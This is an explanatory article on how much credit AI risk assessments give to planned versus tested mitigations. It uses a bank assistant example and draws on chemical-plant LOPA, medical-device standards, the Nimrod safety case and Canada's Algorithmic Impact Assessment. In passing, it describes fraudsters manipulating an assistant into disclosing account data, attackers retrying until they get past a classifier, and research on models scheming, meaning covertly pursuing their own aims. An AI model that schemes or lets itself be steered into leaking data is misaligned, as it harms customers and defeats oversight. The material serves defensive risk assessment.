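# Credit for mitigations in AI risk assessments: planned controls, implemented controls and evidence

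## What it means to give a control credit

An AI risk assessment estimates how much harm an AI system could do. A developer, a buyer or a public body makes one before deciding whether to release the system and on what terms. A control is any measure meant to lower a risk, which AI developers more often call a "mitigation" or "safeguard". The assessment usually gives both the inherent risk, which is the risk without any controls, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the assessor takes the controls into account. The difference between the two is the mitigation credit, the amount by which the assessor lowers the estimate because of a control.

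The credit given to controls often determines whether a system is released. Few people would release a system with a high inherent risk, but many would if they believed that its controls removed nine tenths of that risk. That belief is hardest to check when the controls do not exist yet. Engineers in chemical plants and aircraft design have long had rules for how much credit they may give a safeguard, but the methods for AI are new. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found little research on how to estimate the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and some of that research gave scores with little explanation of how to derive them.

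### Two estimates of one system

Suppose a bank wants to release an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts on a website, in a mobile app and over the telephone. The harmful event is a reply that discloses one customer's account details to somebody else, either because the assistant opens the wrong record or because a fraudster manipulates the assistant into revealing them. With every control switched off, the bank's testers find one such reply in 20,000 conversations. The bank expects two million conversations a year, so the inherent risk is 100 disclosures a year. To reduce this, the bank proposes a classifier, a separate model that inspects inputs or outputs and flags or blocks harmful ones. It would check each reply before it reaches the customer and block any that contains another person's details.

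The figure of 100 is hard to estimate because it describes a system that nobody intends to run. Accident records mostly come from systems that already had controls, so an assessor who takes inherent risk from them and then gives credit for those controls counts them twice. The consultancy Risktec, in *Inherently Confusing*, advises gathering data on how often the initiating event happens (its examples are a wire rope breaking and a hoist brake failing) before taking any credit. The bank's testers did the equivalent when they counted wrong replies with the checks off. An error in the inherent figure carries through to the result. If the true figure is 300 rather than 100, a control that removes nine tenths of it leaves 30 disclosures a year, not 10.

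The term "residual risk" is also ambiguous. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the United States standards agency NIST, borrows two versions of it from an older management framework. Actual residual risk is what remains after managers have acted. Target residual risk is the amount an organisation would prefer to carry, knowing that its managers have acted or will act. Before anyone installs the classifier, the bank's actual residual risk is 100 and its target residual risk might be 10. If an assessment has a single box marked "residual risk", the reader has to guess which of the two it holds. NIST's own wording is somewhat ambiguous too. Its glossary ties residual risk to responses that people have "documented and performed", but under its instructions practitioners revise the analysis and record residual risk once they have determined the responses, which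 can be months before anyone performs them.

### Planned, implemented and evidenced controls

A control can be planned, implemented or evidenced. A control is planned when somebody has decided on it or promised it but it does not yet operate, for example when the bank's board has approved the classifier and an engineer has a delivery date. An implemented control operates in the deployed system, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. The classifier is therefore implemented on the day it starts inspecting live replies. It becomes evidenced when the bank also has records or tests showing that it operates and how well.

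The evidence can include logs showing that the classifier ran on every conversation. The bank can also give the classifier replies that contain another customer's details and count how many it blocks, or commission red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail or cause harm. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends verifying controls after implementation, both individually and in combination. Verifying them individually helps to locate a weak component, while verifying them in combination can expose faults that appear only when sound components interact. Some developers then present the results in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

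The amount of evidence also matters. If the classifier blocks 18 of 20 test replies, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the residual risk could be anywhere from 1 to 32 disclosures a year. Blocking 900 of 1,000 gives the same rate but narrows the interval to about 88% to 92%, or 8 to 12 disclosures a year. Even the larger test covers only the kinds of reply the testers thought to include. The Frontier Model Forum warns that findings depend on how closely the test resembles real use, and that in-house teams may have blind spots.

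An older American scale makes the three states visible in numbers. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from 2012, grades the severity of a weakness from 10 down to 0, partly by the state of the control that should fix it:

| Score | State of the relevant control |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | Neither implemented nor planned, or no suitable measure known |
| 8 | Planned but not implemented, with compensating controls at least minimally effective |
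| 5 | Partially implemented and somewhat effective |
| 2 | Fully implemented and somewhat effective |
| 0 | Fully implemented, assessed and effective |

A plan changes the score by at most two points, and the description also requires other working controls to be in place in the meantime. A bank with only a plan fits neither of the top two rows. A control earns the last two points when somebody has assessed it and found it effective. The scores are ordered grades that also reflect how exposed the weakness is, so an 8 does not mean that 80% of the risk remains. An assessor needs a formula to calculate a figure like that.

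### The formula

For one control, residual risk is

R = R₀ × (1 − p × c × e)

where R₀ is the inherent risk and p is the probability that the control is in place at deployment. Coverage, c, is the share of the system's use on which the control operates. Effectiveness, e, is the share of harmful events that the control stops where it operates. The three multiply because a control stops an event only if it exists, operates on that conversation and works. The mitigation credit is R₀ × p × c × e.

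Let the bank's classifier have an effectiveness of 0.9.

| Situation | p | c | e | Residual risk per year | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No classifier | 0 | – | – | 100 | 0 |
| In place on every channel | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 90 |
| In place, but not on the telephone line (5% of use) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 14.5 | 85.5 |
| Planned for every channel, 60% likely to be ready | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 46 | 54 |

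The small gap in coverage raises the residual figure by almost half, from 10 to 14.5. It also sets a floor, because even a perfect classifier on the website and the app would leave 5 disclosures a year on the telephone line. Small changes in effectiveness near the top of its range also matter. If the classifier's effectiveness falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the residual risk on the channels it covers doubles.

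The arithmetic depends on assumptions that an assessor should state. Using c as a share of all conversations assumes that harmful events are spread evenly across channels. Multiplying p by e assumes that the chance of delivery is unrelated to the quality of what is delivered, but a classifier finished in a hurry may arrive on time and work poorly. The formula also counts events without accounting for their severity, whereas NIST calculates exposure as the loss from an event times its probability. Some controls reduce that loss without preventing the event, such as freezing an account within a minute of a disclosure. A figure such as 14.5 looks more exact than its inputs allow. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from the risk literature that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

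### Why an estimate may use 46 and a release gate should not

The 46 in the last row differs in kind from the 10 and the 14.5. It is an average over two possible worlds:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46

In one case, the classifier is running on release day and disclosures occur at a rate of 10 a year. In the other, it is missing and the rate is 100. The bank's system does not produce 46 a year in either case.

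The average is appropriate for forecasts in which errors in one direction can offset errors in the other. A finance department can use 46 to decide how much money to set aside for compensation. A bank with thirty such projects, each with its own independent plan, can expect an average of about 46 disclosures per project. The average can also be used to rank risks for next year's budget.

A release gate is a rule that forbids deployment until stated conditions are met. Suppose the bank's gate allows no more than 50 disclosures a year. The system passes with an assessed figure of 46, but there is a 40% chance that it goes live at twice the permitted rate. The result would also depend on a guess about a schedule, since any p above about 0.56 brings the figure under 50. Adding a safety margin does not help. A 20% margin raises 46 to 55, which is still a rate the system will never have.

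The gate should use 100 until someone has shown that the control works. By release day the classifier will either be running or not, and someone can check. The probability of 0.6 reflects the bank's uncertainty at the time of writing. Checking removes that uncertainty with little effort, so there is little reason to include it in a decision that can wait for the check. For an implemented but untested classifier, the uncertainty is in e rather than p, and a test resolves it. Risk-management standards, as Ziosi and colleagues describe them, call for reassessing the risk after implementing the mitigations and, if it is still unacceptable, adding more or halting the deployment. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence among its members, who apply mitigations to a model with dangerous capabilities, evaluate their effectiveness and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

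### Several layers

AI developers rarely rely on one control. Suppose the bank adds two more to its classifier, now running on every channel: a permission check that limits which records the assistant can open, and a monitor that cuts off suspicious conversations. Each stops 90% of the disclosures that reach it. If they fail independently, what gets through shrinks tenfold at every layer:

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1

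That is one disclosure in ten years, from three controls, none of which is exceptional. The figure assumes that the controls fail independently, which is a strong assumption, because the disclosures that get past one control are likely to be the ones that are hard to catch. If the permission check and the monitor each stop only half of what reaches them after the classifier, the result is 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 disclosures a year, twenty-five times as many.

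A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several controls at once. All three of the bank's controls need to know who the customer is, and all three get the answer from the same login service. If that service returns the wrong identity, the permission check opens the wrong record, and the classifier and the monitor see nothing amiss. Give such a fault a 5% chance of being present:

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.095

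The residual risk rises from 0.1 to about 5.1 disclosures a year, and the shared fault accounts for 98% of the new total. Adding a fourth layer that used the same login service would lower the total only to about 5.0, while halving the chance of the shared fault would lower it to 2.6. Like the figure of 46, 5.1 is an average, here of a system that almost never leaks and one with no working protection.

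To find shared faults, an assessor has to examine controls in pairs and groups. NIST suggests, for risks in general, that an organisation with separate register entries for a website outage and a help-desk outage may need a third entry for both happening at once. Similarly, an assessor who multiplies the effectiveness of separately tested controls leaves out faults that could make them fail together.

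### Attackers do not spread themselves evenly

The figure of 14.5 for a classifier with 95% coverage holds for accidents, which happen on the telephone line roughly in proportion to how much customers use it. It doesn't hold for fraud, because fraudsters choose their channel and will use the telephone once they learn that the telephone assistant has no classifier.

The formula still works if c is the share of harmful attempts, rather than of ordinary use, that encounters the control. Suppose that 60 of the bank's 100 yearly disclosures are accidents and fraudsters cause the other 40. The control reduces the accidents to 60 × 0.145 = 8.7. If every fraudster moves to the telephone, all 40 of their disclosures still happen, and the total is 48.7. If all 100 disclosures were deliberate, a control covering 95% of use could leave the risk unchanged.

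This is threat shifting, which NIST described in its 2012 guide. Adversaries respond to a safeguard by changing their timing, target, resources or method, and the more sophisticated ones tend to take the path of least resistance. A change of target may lower the bank's residual risk without reducing the amount of fraud, because the fraudsters have turned to a competitor.

Effectiveness falls in the same way, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Against a persistent attacker, the classifier's value depends on how long it takes to find a way through and whether anybody notices in the meantime. The Frontier Model Forum lists the effort needed to circumvent a safeguard as an input for residual-risk models, along with expert estimates of how capable and persistent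 the likely adversaries are. It also reports that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the estimates err on the cautious side.

### Reasons to discount a plan

An estimate can legitimately use an average, but it still needs a realistic p, and there are reasons to expect assessors to set p too high. One reason is that controls can be delayed. If the bank releases its assistant on schedule but the classifier arrives three months late, there will be 25 disclosures in the first quarter and 7.5 over the other three, for a yearly total of 32.5 instead of the 10 given in the assessment.

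Plans also change in scope. Engineers may leave the telephone line unchecked because checking speech in real time makes the assistant slow to answer. They may ship the classifier in a mode that only records bad replies, because it has been blocking too many good ones. The project manager can report the control as delivered in both cases. In the recording mode it prevents nothing, so the rate stays at 100.

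The planned classifier's performance is also untested, so its 0.9 comes from a supplier's brochure, another product or an optimistic guess. These shortfalls compound. If the classifier has a 60% chance of being ready, misses the telephone line and turns out to stop 70% of disclosures where it operates, the expected figure is 100 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.7), or about 60 disclosures a year rather than 46. Existing controls can lose effectiveness too, as NIST points out, but the bank can detect the decline by retesting them, which it can't do with a planned control.

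The person choosing the numbers may also want the answer to be yes. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the estimate from 46 to 19, and no measurement available before the delivery date can show that the change was wrong. Someone could make that change without being dishonest. NIST lists overconfidence among the biases that practitioners should look for, including the tendency to exaggerate one's ability to handle a threat. Hiring an outsider may not solve the problem. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer often chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope and in some cases could veto publication of bad results.

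That research shows that assessors have an incentive to inflate p, but not how far they inflate it in practice. An organisation could check its own estimates by recording how many promised controls are in operation on the promised date. If the bank's records showed that thirty of its last fifty were, 0.6 would be a measured rate, at least for controls of a similar kind.

### The case for giving plans some credit

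Refusing all credit to plans also misleads, because it overstates the risk. If a bank nearly always delivers what it promises, an estimate of 100 disclosures a year that ignores its plans is wrong as a forecast. NIST, at least for risk registers, tells practitioners to account for both existing and planned controls when they estimate likelihood and impact. This makes sense for a register, which helps managers set priorities. If two risks both stand at 100 and one has a funded remedy due next month, a manager with money for one more project should spend it on the other, but a register that ignores plans would show the two as equal.

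A product team also has less reason to write a plan for controls early, or to show it to the assessor at all, if a dated and funded plan gets no more credit than having no plan. Early planning matters because controls take time to build, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that some organisations use risk forecasts to schedule that work in advance. Managers may also come to disregard the risk figure if the rule always produces the worst one.

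Most of this can be met without lowering today's estimate. The assessor can report 100 as the actual residual risk and 10 as the target, and put 46 in the budget forecast if one is needed. The bank can then grant conditional approval for the assistant to go live once the classifier operates on all three channels and has blocked at least 90% of an agreed set of test replies. This tells the engineers what they have to build and means the approval is already in place when the test results arrive, but the plan hasn't lowered the risk estimate used for the release decision. The condition has to be met before release, and someone outside the product team should confirm that it has been. Letting the system go live now on the condition that the classifier is added by spring still gives credit for a plan, even with a dated remediation plan like those United States federal agencies keep.

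In the meantime, the bank can limit the release. The Frontier Model Forum describes staged deployment, in which a developer starts with a small group under close monitoring and widens access as it validates the controls. If the bank opens the assistant to 2% of its customers, whom it selects, and their use is typical, it should expect 2 disclosures a year, even with no credit for the classifier. This limit on customer numbers is also a control, but it already operates and anyone can verify it by counting accounts.

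Waiting can still do harm in some cases. Suppose the assistant would replace a call centre whose staff mistakenly disclose 150 customers' details a year. The bank might then reasonably release the assistant at 100 a year, and it could openly justify the release on that figure without claiming credit for a classifier it hasn't built yet.

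## Chemical plants and aircraft: older rules for counting a safeguard

Chemical engineers have been deciding for decades how much credit a safeguard deserves. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* describes layer of protection analysis (LOPA) as the dominant method in the American process industry. The method's founding book appeared in 2001. Later guidelines, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) says build on that book, give more guidance on choosing failure figures for common safeguards and cover the management systems a plant needs before it can use those figures.

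LOPA takes one cause and one consequence at a time. An analyst estimates how many times a year the cause, or initiating event, will happen and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. (The bank's classifier, with an effectiveness of 0.9, would have a failure probability of 0.1.) The product is the yearly frequency of the accident, which the analyst compares with the highest frequency the company will tolerate. The conference paper *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* uses one "credit" to mean a failure probability of 0.1, so a safeguard that fails 1 time in 100 earns two credits.

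The calculation has no term for the chance that a safeguard will be ready on time. In the standard method, a safeguard that qualifies as an independent protection layer gets its full credit and any other safeguard gets none.

### The tests for a protection layer

To qualify, a safeguard has to be specific, independent, dependable and auditable. It is specific if it detects and stops the accident in question, and independent if neither the initiating event nor the failure of another layer can disable it. It is dependable if it works as often as the analyst claims, and auditable if somebody can inspect it and check the records.

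GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* applies these tests to an alarm on a high-pressure separator. If the liquid in this vessel falls too low, pressure can escape into the equipment downstream and rupture it. A controller normally closes a valve before that happens. The alarm counts as a separate layer because it measures the liquid level directly, has its own connections and hardware, is available at least 90% of the time and can be routinely inspected.

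A very similar alarm gets no credit in a worked example from the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026). Operators draw liquid from a group of storage spheres and must switch to another when one runs low. The accident begins when an operator watching the level gauge fails to switch in time. The gauge and its low-level alarm are inspected every year under government regulation, but the analysts give them no credit because they are "part of the cause". A second alarm reads from a transmitter in the plant's safety system and leaves the operator more than 60 minutes to act. The analysts accept this alarm as a possible protection layer, if the operator is quick enough, and recommend describing the response in a trouble-shooting guide.

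Credit therefore depends on the accident as well as the device. Primatech, another consultancy, notes that the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario but not in another, and that mistakes about this are common. An AI developer who gives a classifier a single effectiveness figure for every kind of harm would make a similar mistake.

These rules still allow planned safeguards in the calculation. *Spotlight on Safety*, in the institute's magazine CEP, describes LOPA as a check on safeguards "that exist or are being proposed". An engineer designing a plant can enter a valve that nobody has bought yet and use the result to see how reliable it will have to be. That required reliability is a target in the same sense as the bank's target residual risk. According to Process Improvement Institute (2011), to earn actual credit the plant must also maintain the protection layer, validate the failure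 probability it has chosen, and document and periodically audit both.

The conference paper *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* reports that engineers normally confirm a safeguard's effectiveness and independence by the end of the analysis. They often leave its auditability until someone has to carry out the audit, which may never happen.

### Alarms and the people who answer them

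An alarm prevents an accident only if a person notices it, works out what is wrong and acts in time, so analysts limit the credit for an alarm more tightly than for a valve. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, says assessors typically assume that an operator will fail to act correctly 1 time in 10, even in a well-designed system. Anyone who claims a lower failure rate has to show exceptional care in the design of alarms, instructions and training, and has to monitor the arrangements afterwards. According to Process Improvement Institute, some companies give human response no credit, partly because error rates at a particular site are hard to measure.

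The equipment also limits how much credit an alarm can earn. In the example calculations in *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, the sensor, logic, display and final valve together contribute 0.045 to the failure probability when they belong to the ordinary control system, and 0.024 when they meet a higher safety rating. Both figures are above 0.01, the maximum for two credits, so such an alarm could not earn two credits even with a perfect operator. With ordinary hardware and an operator who fails 1 time in 10, the alarm fails about 14% of the time, which is too often for one credit. To reach the required 10%, the operator could fail only about 6 times in 100.

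Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* advises giving credit to only one alarm per event in most cases, because a single operator at a single display has to answer them all. The exception is an alarm out in the plant with a fully independent operator beside it.

Slides by HSE (2016) list three reasons to give an operator no credit as a safeguard. The operator may have to use a valve that belongs to another layer of protection, may rely on the control system's own sensor, or may have other demands on their time. Companies that plan to have staff review an AI system's flagged outputs could check their reviewers for the same problems.

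### The same plant with and without the alarm's credit

Suppose a controller regulates the pressure in a vessel and fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. When it fails, the pressure climbs. An alarm then calls an operator, and this layer fails 1 time in 10. If the operator doesn't stop the rise, a relief valve opens, and it fails 1 time in 100. The vessel ruptures only if all three fail:

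0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is one rupture in 10,000 years, which exactly meets the company's target of 0.0001 a year. Then a reviewer discovers that the alarm and the controller read the same pressure sensor. If the sensor sticks at a normal reading, the controller lets the pressure climb and the alarm stays silent. The reviewer removes the alarm's credit:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

The estimate is now ten times higher and misses the target. The plant has not changed, so the first estimate was wrong, even though each failure rate in it may have been accurate.

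Giving the alarm no credit is harsh, because some controller failures have nothing to do with the sensor. The article on dependent layers says that full credit may be too optimistic in such cases and that no credit is pessimistic. Suppose the sensor causes a third of the controller's failures. The alarm is useless in that third and fails 1 time in 10 in the rest, so its overall failure probability is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.4. The frequency of rupture is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0004 a year. This is a better forecast than giving full credit or none, but it depends on knowing that the share is a third. The decision doesn't depend on the exact share, because the plant had no margin to begin with and any sharing takes it over the target. Fitting a second sensor for the alarm would solve the problem.

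Protection layers can share more than sensors. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes "almost" independent layers, which have separate components and share only a supply of compressed air, electricity or cooling water.

### Two verifications for medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, distinguishes more directly between a planned control and a working one. It requires the manufacturer to verify that each risk control has been implemented, to verify separately that it is effective, and to record both results.

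Suppose the designers of an infusion pump decide on a software limit to prevent overdoses. For the first verification, an engineer confirms that the finished pump's software contains the limit. For the second, testers try to program overdoses and check whether the pump blocks them. A pump can pass one check and fail the other. The limit may have worked in a prototype but been left out of the production version, or it may be present in every pump but set too high to protect a child.

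The standard also requires the manufacturer to look for new hazards that the control itself creates, such as a limit that blocks a large dose a patient urgently needs. It doesn't prescribe how much credit to give a control or how much risk is acceptable. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and judge the residual risk against them once the controls are in place.

### The Nimrod safety case

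The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006 one Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

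The aircraft had a safety case, as regulations had required since September 2002. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which describes how the safety case was prepared. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004 it nevertheless gave the impression that it had finished, and it deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The hazard that destroyed XV230 carried both labels, so the two percentages overlap, and the share of hazards needing further work was at least 40% and less than 70%.

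That hazard was H73, a fire started by the hot-air duct, which BAE Systems had not assessed properly. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that George Baber, who led the team, later said it had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable". He accepted that a higher grade would have been right and would have led to further action. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the BAE Systems reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had played no part in writing the safety case.

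Some of these errors concerned unfinished work. Anyone could have found the open and unclassified hazards by counting them, and a release gate that blocked safety cases with open hazards would have stopped the handover. BAE Systems left analysis undone, whereas the bank was missing a piece of equipment, its classifier, but the effect on the reader was similar. The project team and QinetiQ believed that the risks had been dealt with before anyone had examined them.

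A gate of that kind would not have been enough, because the project team did eventually give H73 a rating, and the rating was wrong. This second group of errors concerned protection that people assumed the aircraft already had. Haddon-Cave found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Thirty years without a fire of this kind would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about one in ten years for the whole fleet, and only if the aircraft and its use had stayed the same. But both changed. The manufacturer added another duct in about 1979 and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989, the airframes aged, and the RAF flew them harder from the late 1990s. In November 2004 a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave calls a missed "wake up call".

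The safety case also failed to address the lack of fire suppression in the compartment. In LOPA's terms, the aircraft had no protection layer after ignition, so a low risk estimate depended entirely on keeping fuel away from hot metal.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He made that judgement in hindsight, and he also blamed other things, including budget cuts and delays to the replacement aircraft. Without those delays, XV230 would probably have left service before 2006. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2014), a regulator that Britain set up in response. The government rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", which he had hoped would remind people that they were managing risk rather than assuming safety.

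The current British manual for military aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, separates plans from evidence by stage. While the Ministry of Defence (MOD) is buying an aircraft, mitigations have to appear in its safety requirements. Once the aircraft is in service, the manual requires that "All Risk mitigations are evidenced", with a named owner for each. The manual also calls for a check on whether safety reports from actual flying have supported or contradicted the effectiveness that the owner claimed. MOD's *SMP11. Hazard Log* has staff record "proposed or implemented" measures in the same log, so a safety case that cites the log as proof of control has to state which measures are proposed and which are implemented. Haddon-Cave passes on a related warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, about cases that claim every identified hazard has been acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to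 the log, when the real argument is less tidy.

### How far the rules carry over to AI

AI developers have borrowed the safety case from these older industries, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the developers have left out much of what made it useful. The paper reviews safety cases and proposals from AI companies, research groups and the British government's AI Security Institute. Most of these safety cases and proposals begin once the model exists. Testers look for dangerous behaviour, fail to find it and conclude that the model is safe to deploy. In aerospace, testing is one step in an argument that starts with the design, and engineers keep revising that argument until the aircraft is retired. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, gathering evidence from the time they choose the training data.

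This criticism is fair, though an AI developer cannot follow the advice completely. An aircraft designer can calculate the load a wing will bear, but nobody can yet work out from a language model's training how it will respond to every request, so tests of the finished model have to support more of the argument. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for AI. Their paper also compares documents rather than accident records, so it can't show that the fuller kind of safety case would make AI systems safer. The Nimrod had a safety case in the tradition the paper recommends. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the danger, which they call "paper safety". They also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence.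 They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

The test of independence carries over well, because an assessor can apply it without knowing any failure rates. In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants to reduce the risk that a model helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The developer first trains the model on human feedback, then adds deliberative alignment, which trains it to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A LOPA analyst would hesitate to count these as two layers, because both work by training the same model and one cleverly worded request might get past both. The analyst would have more reason to count a separate classifier as a second layer, provided that the same wording did not fool it too.

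Failure rates are harder to transfer. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A tenfold reduction would earn one LOPA credit. But a relief valve's failure rate can be based on experience with many similar valves. The scheming figures come from researchers' tests of particular models, and a new model would need new tests.

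AI developers do have one advantage in being able to test quickly. Showing with 95% confidence that a control fails no more than 1 time in 10 takes 29 successes in a row, and showing that it fails no more than 1 time in 100 takes 299. An automated test can produce that many results in an afternoon, while testing relief valves that many times would take far longer. However, the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. That is reasonable for pressure surges but not for attackers like the bank's fraudsters, who can keep trying until a request gets through and then reuse it.

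Attackers also complicate the first number in the LOPA calculation, the frequency of the initiating event. A weak relief valve doesn't make the pressure rise more often, so the analyst can estimate the initiating event and the safeguard separately. If word spreads that an AI system's safeguards are easy to defeat, more people will try to misuse it, so the frequency of attempts rises with the failure probability. An assessment of AI misuse needs both safety and security analysis, but safety engineers have traditionally left deliberate attacks to security specialists, and Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases developed as separate fields.

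Chemical engineers can also look up accepted failure figures, and car makers have an international standard for how reliable a safety function must be. The nearest equivalent in AI is the safety levels that each developer defines for itself under voluntary commitments. Until AI has accepted figures, an assessor can refuse credit to any control that is not specific, independent and auditable. If a control meets all three criteria, the assessor can report its failure rate as a measured range, name the attacks that the testers tried, and measure the rate again when someone discovers a new attack.

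## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: a fixed discount for reported controls

Canadian federal departments use a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to decide how tightly to control an automated system. Departments get a fixed discount on the score if they report enough controls. The questionnaire supports the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, maintains the questionnaire. According to the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the directive covers systems that make or support decisions about people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone may enter Canada or receive a benefit. The directive applies to simple rule-based software as well as AI.

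Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assistant deputy minister in charge of a program normally has to complete the assessment and release the final results before the system goes into production. The current guidance, the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), recommends a team with mixed expertise. The team answers the questions at the start of the design phase and again before production, to check that the results describe the system it built. The department publishes the second version in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the government's public data site. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

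### How the score works

The questionnaire has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score, which rises with, for example, the sensitivity of the data and the difficulty of reversing a decision. The mitigation answers cover consultations, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and they add up to a separate score. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the raw score stands. If it reaches 80%, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level:

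| Level | Impact | Score | Raw scores that the deduction moves down a level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | None |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | Just above 25% to about 29.4% |
| III | High | 51–75% | Just above 50% to about 58.8% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | Just above 75% to about 88.2% |

The last column is each boundary divided by 0.85. For level III, 50 / 0.85 is about 58.8. A raw score of 85 to 99 out of 169 points can therefore fall from level III to level II, though the limits of this range could shift slightly because the published ranges leave a gap between 50% and 51%.

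Suppose a department builds a system that assesses applications for a disability benefit, and its raw score is 55%, which is level III. Eighty percent of the 77 mitigation points is 61.6, so if points come in whole numbers, the department needs 62 for the deduction. With 61 points the score stays at 55%, but with 62 it falls to 55 × 0.85 = 46.75%, which is level II. A system with a raw score of 70% would stay in level III with the same 62 points, because its score would fall only to 59.5%. The deduction lowers the level for just over a quarter of the raw score range.

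### What changes between level III and level II

The level determines which duties apply. Before the Secretariat amended the directive in 2025, these were the main differences between the two levels:

| Duty | Level II | Level III |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human involvement | The system may decide without direct human involvement | People must be able to intervene during the process, and a person makes the final decision |
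| Approval to operate | None | The deputy head, the department's most senior official |
| Notice | A plain-language notice wherever the department offers the service | The same notice, plus published documentation about the system |
| Explanation | A general explanation of common results | An explanation to each person whose application the department refuses |
| Training | Documentation on the design and functions | The same documentation, plus completed training courses |

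The first row shows the most important change for applicants. At 55%, the directive requires an official to make the final decision on each disability claim, but at 46.75% it allows the system to refuse a claim by itself. The department may still choose to have an official decide.

Peer review is required at both levels. It is no longer required only if a system falls to level I. A level IV system needs at least two expert reviewers. In its 2026 guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still lists the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

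### One discount for every kind of control

In terms of the formula R = R₀ × (1 − p × c × e), the Canadian rule sets p × c × e at 0.15 for departments that reach the threshold and at 0 for all others. The credit therefore does not depend on how well any particular control works. A 15% lower score also does not mean 15% fewer wrong decisions, because the raw score adds up points for many different concerns.

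Chemical engineers would object that the rule does not require a control to be specific to the harm. The main danger of the disability system is wrongly refusing people. Removing names from the data and keeping the system off the internet protect applicants' privacy, but neither prevents a wrong refusal. An audit trail can help an official reverse a wrong refusal, but only if somebody challenges it. The mitigation questions cover all of these measures, which together can help earn a discount on the whole raw score, including the part that reflects wrong refusals.

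A department can lose 15 of the 77 points and still receive the full deduction. Consultations account for only 10 points, so a department that consulted nobody could qualify if it scored well elsewhere. But a department that improves its controls enough to raise its score from 20 points to 60 receives no deduction.

Teams can see their score as they work. On an earlier version of the online form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invited them to use the tool as many times as they needed during design and implementation. A team one point short of the discount might add a useful control, but it could get the same score by interpreting a doubtful answer more generously.

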